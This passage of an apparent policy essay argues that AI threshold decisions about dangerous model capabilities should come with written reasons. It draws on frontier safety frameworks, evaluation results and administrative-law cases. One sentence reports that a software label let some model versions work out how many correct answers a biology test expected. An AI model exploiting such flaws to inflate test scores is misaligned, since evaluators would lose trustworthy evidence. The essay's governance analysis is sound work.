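# Duties to give reasons for AI threshold decisions

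## What a threshold decision is and why reasons might constrain it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many of these companies have published safety frameworks, which describe certain levels of ability in advance and attach extra precautions to each. A threshold decision is a decision that a model has, has not, or may have crossed a stated level of dangerous capability or risk. Companies make most of these decisions, and governments have begun to make some. Test scores inform the decisions but seldom settle them, so much depends on the decider's judgment and on what the decider writes down about it.

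### Capability thresholds and what follows from crossing one

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, sorts thresholds mainly by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of computation spent on training. The EU's AI Act uses one to put stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A risk threshold caps the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation guidance, for instance, allows failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is an ability that may make a model unacceptably dangerous without added safeguards.

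Most frameworks use capability thresholds, largely as a compromise. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that thresholds should in principle be based on risk, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. They described training compute as easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk. They recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

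One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections that include classifier guards (separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), controls on which trusted users get exemptions, continual testing for ways around the guards, and security measures.

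OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

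### Where judgment comes in

Some of the discretion lies in the wording, such as how much help counts as "significant". A novice whose chance of success rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred has received a tenfold boost but will still almost certainly fail. Two careful people could disagree about whether that crosses Anthropic's line, and the definition would not settle the disagreement. Adding numbers only partly removes this discretion. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but the doubling counts only if it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic revised that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, remarking that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

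Test results can also conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to report its tests and safeguards, gives a clear example. To judge whether Astra reached the High level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared each score with an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts perform. Astra refused some questions because OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain dangerous requests, so the company also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

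| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the raw scores, Astra passes two tests and fails two. With the adjustment it passes three, the number OpenAI relied on. OpenAI also suspects that two of those three may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high on them for the results to distinguish between models. So the conclusion depends on OpenAI's choices about how to treat a refusal, how many passes are enough, and how much weight to give a saturated test. These choices are defensible. For example, a model that declines to answer may well know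 the answer.

The cybersecurity evidence was also mixed. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The set-ups differed, which might explain the gap. In the browser test, OpenAI let Astra run for 29 hours and use up to 64 subsidiary agents. Its first successful attack was on a version that lacked some production defenses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Someone had to decide how to reconcile these findings and whether the systems Astra had broken into counted as "many".

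Tests also measure real-world danger only indirectly. No responsible tester would have novices try to build a pathogen with a model's help. OpenAI instead hypothesizes that hands-on laboratory skill is a main bottleneck for would-be attackers, and tests models on questions about it. The proxies for the Critical level in biology are more remote. In one test, the model has to predict mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, a task OpenAI acknowledges is not directly relevant to the threat. It set a preliminary cut-off using an empirical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats all its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might draw out more than its testers saw.

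Developers once promised something closer to a fixed test. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It wrote in the policy's changelog that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be triggered well short of the real danger, and that the most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand was impractical. OpenAI has moved in the same direction, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to a "holistic risk assessment process". Saturation also makes fixed tests less useful, since a score that every new model achieves cannot mark a boundary for long. Anthropic concedes that flexibility has a drawback, because parties may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is.

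### Who decides, and what they can find

A company makes threshold decisions under its own policy. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. Its staff draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether it is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the leadership decides whether they suffice. A company can also change its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

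An agency is a public authority to which a legislature has given power over some subject, as the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power over air pollution. It decides under law and cannot rewrite the statute that empowers it. People harmed by its decision can often ask a court to examine whether the decision was lawful, a process called judicial review. The court normally works from the administrative record, meaning the documents and evidence the agency had when it decided, so the agency usually cannot defend a weak decision with evidence it found afterwards.

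Either kind of decider can find that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence cannot rule out that it has. OpenAI made all three findings about Astra within a month. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By September 1, it had gathered more evidence and believed that Astra met the threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In the system card, released two days later, OpenAI also found that Astra fell short of the High level in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

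A cannot-rule-out finding treats the threshold as crossed without claiming that it was, and it can be burdensome. After the August 7 finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of the model with software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computation needed for such monitoring at roughly a fifth of the computation it covers.

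Finding that a model has crossed a threshold is easily confused with finding that a crossing cannot be ruled out. In its summary of the biology results, OpenAI wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level, but in the detailed assessment it wrote that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. The safeguards may be the same either way, but the two findings need different support. A finding that a model has a dangerous ability requires evidence of that ability, while a precautionary finding requires explaining what remains unknown, why the doubt should count against the model, and what result would remove it.

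Discretion matters more when the decider has a stake in the outcome. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own view that its earlier policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The 2026 rewrite weakened that incentive by softening the consequences. Williams and Freund still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

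### Three ways that reasons could constrain the decider

One response would be to remove the discretion and return to fixed scores, but this would bring back the problems that led developers to move away from them. Another is to leave the judgment with the decider and require them to explain it in writing.

Writing down the reasons for a decision can expose gaps in them. Experts in a meeting can agree that a model "looks High" without noticing that they agree for different reasons, or that nobody has dealt with the test that came out the other way. Whoever drafts the explanation has to put the steps in order, and a missing step is harder to overlook on paper. A drafter who writes that Astra passed three of four biology tests has to address the fourth, and why refusals count as passes. This helps even if no outsider reads the explanation, but it depends on drafting the explanation before the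 decision is made. An author who already knows the required answer is more likely to avoid mentioning a gap than to report it.

Stated reasons can also commit the decider in later cases. *Giving Reasons*, a 1995 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, argues this on the grounds that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a company restricts a model "because it passed three of our four tests". That reason applies to every model that passes three of the four, including models the company has not built yet, so by giving it the company commits itself to treating the next such model the same way. A strong enough opposing consideration can outweigh that commitment, but the company would then need to explain why it departed from its earlier reason. It would have no such burden if it had announced the restriction without giving a reason. Schauer thought this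 helped explain why some legal deciders give no reasons. Juries return verdicts without them, and the US Supreme Court usually declines to hear a case without saying why.

How much a reason commits a decider depends on how the reason is worded. "On the totality of the evidence" fits any outcome, so it commits the decider to almost nothing. A decider who foresees the commitment has a motive to write this vaguely. The motive is sometimes respectable, because the decider may not know enough about future models to bind itself wisely. Changing the tests can also weaken the commitment. In the Astra system card, OpenAI retired two biology tests and introduced three new ones, so reasons based on the old scores will not carry over neatly to its next model. It explained the change, noting that in one retired test a label in the software had allowed some versions of the model to work out how many correct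 answers to look for. Schauer's argument allows such revisions but implies that they should come with their own reasons, which others can compare with the earlier ones.

Finally, reasons let a reviewer test the decision. An outsider told only that Astra is High in biology can believe it or not, but one who also has the scores and the method can check whether the conclusion holds under a different assumption. For example, OpenAI counted refused questions as correct, which turned a fail into a pass on the tacit-knowledge test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Its method gives about 86 percent on that test, still above the 80 percent cut-off, so OpenAI's count of three passes does not depend on its more generous treatment of refusals. A reviewer can do that arithmetic in a few minutes, but only because OpenAI published both sets of scores.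 When the decider withholds the evidence, a reviewer can test little more than whether the reasons are consistent with each other.

Administrative law is an obvious place to look for standards because courts have long reviewed agencies' reasons and have developed tests for doing so. But no legislature has delegated public power to Anthropic or OpenAI, no court reviews their threshold decisions as it would an agency's, and neither company has to keep an administrative record in the legal sense. Where a statute such as California's SB 53 requires developers to publish or report something, that duty extends only as far as the statute's text. Applying administrative law's tests to a company's decision is therefore a proposal about what companies should do, or what legislatures should require of them, rather than a description of duties companies already have. A court that finds an agency's reasons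 inadequate can send the decision back, while a reader who finds the same fault in a system card can only complain about it.

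## How courts test an agency's reasons

Courts decide most challenges to US federal agencies under section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (*Scope of review* in the U.S. Code). It requires a court to set aside any agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". That phrase doesn't mention reasons. Over several decades, judges developed a duty for agencies to give them, because a court that may not substitute its own view for the agency's has little to examine except how the agency got from its evidence to its decision.

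Section 706 also leaves "all relevant questions of law" to the court. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court relied on those words to end a forty-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts therefore give an agency little deference on what a word like "endanger" means in its statute, and much more on whether the facts amount to endangerment. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, courts review how the agency handled the facts and chose its policy.

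### Only the reasons given at the time count

The rule against after-the-fact reasons comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize a utility holding company, the company's managers bought preferred shares that would have given them more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock under the final plan. The SEC approved the plan only after an amendment required the managers to surrender the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest. It accepted that they had bought the shares honestly, openly and at a fair price, but believed that principles established by the courts barred managers from trading while reorganization plans were under review.

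The Supreme Court read the precedents and found no such principle. The SEC's lawyers then argued instead that managers control the timing of a reorganization, and that the SEC's long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule. The SEC may well have had the power to adopt that rule. But it had not relied on this argument in its order, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground.

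This standard is stricter than the one appeals courts apply to lower courts. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the appeals court affirms, because sending the case back would be wasteful. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained that agencies are different because Congress had given the policy judgment to the SEC, so a court that supplied the missing judgment would be doing the SEC's job.

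The SEC reconsidered the case, rewrote its rationale and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The managers had won only a decision on grounds that the SEC itself was prepared to defend.

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended a program that shielded from deportation many people brought to the United States as children. Nine months later, after a court had found the department's reasons too thin, a new secretary wrote a fuller justification. In Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020), the Supreme Court held that an agency in this position may elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision with new reasons, but may not attach new reasons to the old decision.

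### Disclosing the data

In 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed in. It cited tests at existing plants as a basis for the limit, but released only a summary of the results during the public comment period. Manufacturers received the detailed methods in April 1972, four months after the final rule. Ralph Striker, an engineer working for one manufacturer, concluded that sampling errors had roughly halved one result, from about 0.404 pounds per ton to the 0.202 that the EPA reported. If he was right, a result the EPA had used to show that plants could meet the limit was above it. The EPA added his analysis to the file but did not respond to it.

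In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, sent an EPA rule back to the agency. It held that an agency should generally disclose the basis of a proposed rule when it proposes it, and later evidence as it becomes available. The EPA also had to respond to Striker, a critic of the rule. The court added that an agency need not answer every comment. A critic must show why an alleged mistake might have changed the result, as Striker had done with his arithmetic. In the same passage, the court wrote of the agency's duty to take a "hard look" at the problems before it. Lawyers now use "hard-look review" for the demanding judicial scrutiny that checks whether an agency did so.

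The disclosure rule is less secure than its long use suggests. In Vermont Yankee (1978), the Supreme Court barred judges from adding procedures beyond those the Administrative Procedure Act requires, and the Act requires notice only of a proposed rule's substance or subject. Thirty years later, the D.C. Circuit ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to release unredacted staff studies on whether internet service over power lines would interfere with radio. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, agreed that precedent required this but wrote separately that Portland Cement stood on "a shaky legal foundation". A legislature that wants an agency to publish the evidence behind its findings about AI models would be safer writing that duty into the statute than relying on courts to imply it.

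### Airbags, seat belts and four ways to fail

For the content of the test, courts most often cite the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). In 1977 the US government ordered car makers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect occupants automatically in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 makers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and owners would be able to detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA concluded that the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, might bring little benefit, and rescinded it.

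The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A decision normally fails this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if it is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view could explain it. The Court called its review narrow and said it would uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if it could follow the agency's reasoning.

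NHTSA's treatment of airbags was plainly inadequate. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. Its explanation did not discuss that option at all. The industry's lawyers suggested reasons for rejecting it, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and a possible public backlash. Following Chenery, the Court ignored these reasons because NHTSA had not given them. An agency does not have to discuss every imaginable alternative, but NHTSA had to discuss this one because airbags were one of the two devices its own rule already allowed.

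The seat-belt question was closer, and four of the nine justices would have sided with the agency on detachable belts. Surveys showed that people with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars in them would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. The Supreme Court accepted this as a technical judgment for the agency to make. Without the surveys, NHTSA lacked good evidence of a benefit, but it still had to address an obvious reason to expect one. A manual belt has to be fastened on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists already wore belts sometimes, and many of them might become regular users through inertia. NHTSA could have rejected that argument, but it had not addressed it.

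The Court's remarks on uncertainty may be the most useful part of the opinion for AI thresholds. NHTSA's defenders argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits justified repealing it. The justices agreed that an agency may act on serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence for its conclusion, because the data often do not settle the matter. But the agency must explain what the available evidence shows and, in general, why it should act now instead of looking for more evidence first; merely reciting "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. The same requirement could apply both to an agency that makes a cannot-rule-out finding and to one that cites uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

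### Changes of position and false reasons

Agencies also change their policies, often after an election. The FCC had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, but in 2004 it decided that even a single one could be indecent. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), the Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, the broadcasters' argument that an agency must show that its new policy is better than its old one. The agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy, that the statute permits the new policy and that there are good reasons for it. It must give a more detailed explanation when the new policy rests on findings of fact that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

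The Fox test somewhat constrains threshold determinations, which are largely findings of fact. An agency that found one model dangerous in March and a similar model safe in September would have to acknowledge the difference and explain it, which it could do by pointing to new evidence or better tests. Schauer argues that giving a reason commits the giver in later cases. The Fox test is a rough legal counterpart, although it commits the agency only to explaining a departure.

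In all these tests, courts treat the agency's stated reasons as its real ones. They usually refuse to investigate whether officials had other motives, and a decision is not unlawful just because an official also had political motives. Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) was an exception. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since his first days in office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department had asked only after Commerce approached it.

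Chief Justice John Roberts found that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could have supported adding a citizenship question to the census. He still sent the decision back because the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived", and the court could learn nothing about the actual decision by reviewing a made-up reason. The challengers could prove the reason was contrived only because they had obtained emails and testimony beyond the file that the government first submitted. A well-drafted false reason would probably survive a review confined to the official record.

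### What happens when the reasons fail

A court that finds an agency's reasons inadequate normally sends the decision back to the agency (remand) and may also cancel it (vacatur). Since Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993), the D.C. Circuit has decided whether to cancel by weighing the seriousness of the flaw against the disruption that cancelling would cause. For a safety measure, that choice could matter more than the ruling on the reasons, because remand alone would leave restrictions on a dangerous model in force while the agency rewrote its explanation.

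An agency whose reasons are defective can sometimes fix them easily and sometimes has to abandon the policy, depending on what it really thinks and how much time it has. In Chenery, the SEC reached the same decision again. After State Farm, the Secretary of Transportation required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a 1986 Justice Department brief. After the census ruling, the government dropped the citizenship question because it no longer had time to justify it and still print the forms.

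### Findings of danger

In a few cases, the agency had to decide something similar to whether an AI model is dangerous. The courts' rulings depended heavily on what the statute required the agency to find.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, knew that benzene caused leukemia at high exposures but had little direct evidence about exposures near the existing limit of 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit, which for benzene was 1 part per million. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Four justices reasoned that the statute allowed OSHA to act only against a "significant" risk, and that OSHA had to show that such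 a risk more likely than not existed, rather than leave the industry to prove safety.

Those four justices did not require precision. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant and that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. They left OSHA to draw the line in between and allowed it to use cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them. Four dissenting justices objected that the ruling could leave workers exposed while researchers gathered evidence. In 1987, OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

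A cannot-rule-out finding would probably fail under a statute like the one in the Benzene case, since OSHA's mistake was to treat a lack of proof of safety as enough to regulate. It has a better chance under a precautionary statute. The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) concerned a law that let the EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. Nobody doubted that lead was poisonous, but it also reached people through food, water and paint, and no single study proved that car exhaust was doing the harm.

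Three judges first struck down the rules. Their opinion, printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), accepted the manufacturers' view that the EPA had used the wrong legal standard and that its case was "a speculative and inconclusive one at best". The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion held that to endanger means less than to harm, so the EPA could act before the injury occurred. It also held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm may suffice. For example, a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths might be as much a danger as the certainty of 100 deaths.

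The manufacturers had attacked the studies one at a time. The majority accepted that each was inconclusive but held that the EPA could rely on what they suggested together. An agency working at the edge of scientific knowledge did not need step-by-step proof of cause and effect, but it needed more than a hunch and had to set out its evidence and assumptions so that a court could follow them. AI evaluations often produce similar evidence, with several imperfect tests pointing in roughly the same direction, though a court would still expect the agency to discuss any that point the other way.

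In 1977 Congress wrote Ethyl's approach into the Clean Air Act, which now covers pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. The EPA applied those words to greenhouse gases in 2009. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) quotes the agency's conclusion that vehicle emissions contribute to a climate problem that meets this standard. Industry groups and several states argued that the finding was arbitrary because the EPA had never said what concentration of greenhouse gases, or what amount of warming, was dangerous.

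The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA (2012). The court read the statute as calling for a case-by-case judgment on a sliding scale of probability and harm, which a fixed minimum would distort. It also let the EPA rely on published scientific assessments without redoing the underlying research. Under US law, a finding of danger is therefore not arbitrary merely because it has no numerical cut-off. But the EPA had explained its judgment at length and answered objections in an eleven-volume response to comments.

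The finding remained in force until February 2026, when the EPA withdrew it along with all greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) rests mainly on a new reading of the law, under which this part of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not global climate change. The EPA had also proposed to dispute the climate science, but it left that argument out of the final rule and said it was not making a new finding about danger. This choice probably makes the repeal easier to defend, since under Fox an agency that contradicts its earlier findings of fact must explain itself in more detail. It also makes much of the outcome depend on a question of law, on which courts no longer defer to agencies.

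The repeal does depend partly on evidence. The EPA cites modeling to argue that even eliminating all greenhouse gases from US vehicles would have an effect too small to measure reliably. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) lists the resulting disputes. Opponents asked the EPA to open a comment period on the modeling, a request that resembles the cement makers' complaint half a century earlier. In May they asked the D.C. Circuit to make the EPA complete the administrative record, which the EPA opposed. By mid-August the docket showed no ruling on whether the repeal was lawful. Environmental and public health groups had meanwhile filed another suit over the repeal's procedure (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

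### When an agency declines to act

When an agency finds that an AI model has not crossed a threshold, it usually does nothing, and US courts review inaction much less closely than action. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out executions with drugs it had not approved for that use. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, because such a decision involves the agency's priorities and limited staff, does not coerce anyone, and gives a court little to examine. The presumption does not hold if the statute tells the agency when it must act.

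A refusal to make a rule gets slightly more scrutiny. In 1999 a group of organizations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The EPA denied the petition in 2003, arguing that it lacked the authority and that regulating would be unwise in any case, because the science was uncertain and unilateral rules might weaken the president's position in climate negotiations. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court described its review of such refusals as extremely limited, but it ruled against the agency five to four.

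The statutory question was whether, in the EPA's judgment, the pollution endangered people, and the EPA's diplomatic reasons had no bearing on that. The EPA could decline to regulate if it found no danger, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide. Scientific uncertainty could justify a refusal only if it was too profound for a reasoned judgment, and then the EPA had to say so. General remarks about remaining uncertainty were not enough. The EPA eventually responded with its 2009 endangerment finding.

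Courts review the repeal of an existing protection more strictly than a refusal to regulate. In State Farm, the car makers argued that NHTSA's repeal should get the same lenient treatment as a refusal, but the Supreme Court disagreed because a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier judgment about how to carry out the law. An agency that lifts restrictions on a model would therefore face full review, even though it might have faced none if it had never imposed them.

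Section 706 also lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004) limited this power to specific steps that the law requires. Much would therefore depend on the wording of an AI statute. An agency's failure to review a model would be hard to challenge if the statute says only that it "may" do so. If the statute says the agency "shall determine" within 60 days whether a model meets listed criteria, and publish the result, a "not crossed" finding becomes a decision that a court can examine. Even then, the company concerned will rarely sue over a finding in its favor, and members of the public would have to show that the finding harmed them personally before a federal court would hear them.

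### How hard courts look

Courts apply these tests much more strictly in some cases than in others. On June 6, 1983, eighteen days before State Farm, the Supreme Court decided Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, although nobody could be sure of that. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption and wrote that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

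The commission's candor helped it. It had acknowledged the uncertainty, explained why it thought the risk was small, and pointed out that other figures in the same analysis probably overstated the harm. The case therefore gives a technical agency wide room to be wrong, but little protection if it hides its doubts.

The Court went further in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board for not adequately examining the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Kavanaugh wrote that courts should give agencies substantial deference on how far such a review should reach and how much detail it needs, and that a flaw in the review would not necessarily justify cancelling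 the approval. The law requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not require any particular result, so it is unclear how much of this deference will carry over to statutes that require a finding of danger.

Ohio v. EPA (2024) had the opposite outcome. The EPA wrote a single plan to stop ozone pollution from 23 states drifting into others, and chose controls that it considered cost-effective for the group. Before the plan was final, commenters warned that some states might drop out and asked whether the same controls would still make sense. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, lower courts had suspended the plan in 12 of the states. Five justices put the whole plan on hold while the litigation continued, because the EPA had probably not given the commenters a reasoned answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the answer was apparent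 from the EPA's method, which used nationwide industry data and did not depend on how many states took part.

These rulings are hard to reconcile fully. Agencies tend to win when they have openly confronted a difficult prediction and lose when they have left an important objection unanswered. But judges can disagree about whether an agency has answered an objection, as Barrett's dissent shows, and how closely to read a long technical document is largely up to them.

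In Ethyl, two D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about whether generalist judges should review the science behind agency decisions. Chief Judge David Bazelon considered review of scientific evidence by technically illiterate judges "dangerously unreliable". He wanted courts to insist on open procedures that would expose the evidence to experts and the public. Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written Portland Cement, replied that Congress had given courts the task of checking the substance and that judges should learn enough science to do it. Bazelon's concern is stronger for AI evaluations, because the methods change within months and many of the experts work for the companies under review. But a layperson could understand the flaws in State Farm and Ohio, such as the failure to discuss an obvious option or answer a question.

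### The European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". The reasons must let the people affected understand the decision and let the EU courts review it. As under Chenery, an institution must normally give its reasons with the decision rather than wait for a lawsuit. EU courts also consider separately whether the institution gave adequate reasons and whether those reasons were correct, two questions that American judges tend to merge.

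The leading case on technical decisions is Technische Universität München (1991). The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and asked for the customs exemption for scientific instruments with no European equivalent. The European Commission refused because it believed a European company made a suitable microscope. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the more discretion an institution has on a technical matter, the more important procedural safeguards become. The Commission had to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the university and give adequate reasons.

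The Commission had done none of these properly. It had followed the advice of an expert group whose members lacked the necessary knowledge of the scientific fields in which the university planned to use the microscope. The Court of Justice therefore looked beyond the written reasons to the competence of the people behind them. It is useful to ask about the competence of any panel that advises on a model's abilities in biology or cybersecurity, too.

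In Commission v. Tetra Laval (2005), the Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, which dominated carton packaging, and Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. It predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the machine market. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had some discretion over economic questions. But judges still had to check whether its evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it included all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it could support the conclusion.

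In Tetra Laval, the court demanded particular care because the Commission was forecasting behavior through a long chain of cause and effect. The Commission lost, partly because it had refused to consider the company's promises not to behave in the way it feared. In Baltimore Gas, judges deferred because prediction was difficult, whereas the Tetra Laval court asked for better evidence for the same reason. The legal settings differ, since the Commission was prohibiting a private transaction and the nuclear regulator was setting an assumption for its own licensing boards. Still, a finding that an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe is also a forecast through a long causal chain, and the two approaches could lead to opposite results on the same evidence.

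### England

English law, by contrast, recognizes no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, though fairness can require them in particular circumstances. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed this in R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody (1993). Four men serving mandatory life sentences challenged the way the Home Secretary, a government minister, set the minimum period each had to serve. The trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice sent the minister a recommendation, but he could impose a longer period without explanation. Lord Mustill, giving the main judgment, held that fairness required reasons in this case because the decision determined how many years a man would spend in prison, and without reasons the prisoner could not tell whether it contained an error that a court would correct. The minister had to disclose the substance of the judges' advice and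 explain any departure from it.

Parliament has since filled much of the gap by including duties to give reasons in particular statutes, and judges have continued to imply them where they think fairness requires it. In a 1989 case brought by the company Lonrho, Lord Keith observed that if all the known facts point overwhelmingly to a different decision, a minister who gives no reasons cannot complain when a court infers that he had no rational reason. With an AI model, though, the developer or the government may hold most of the relevant facts. An outsider who has seen none of the test results would struggle to show that they pointed overwhelmingly to a different decision.

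## What an adequate written rationale for an AI threshold decision would contain

A reader can fairly easily turn the courts' tests into questions about any threshold decision, including one that no court will ever review. Some of the practical detail in the list below comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 outside experts and proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models.

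### Seven questions

1. Does the writer state the threshold and explain how they read its vague words? The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1999 that the Food and Drug Administration could not reject health claims for lack of "significant scientific agreement" without giving some idea of what the phrase meant. "Significant help" needs the same treatment: help for whom, with what, and how much. The writer should also identify the version of the model and the safeguards active during testing.

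2. Does the writer set out the evidence they held when they decided? This follows from Chenery's rule against after-the-fact reasons and Portland Cement's rule on disclosing data. Useful evidence includes sample sizes and the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities. Under the STREAM standard, a developer may withhold hazardous details from the public if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them.

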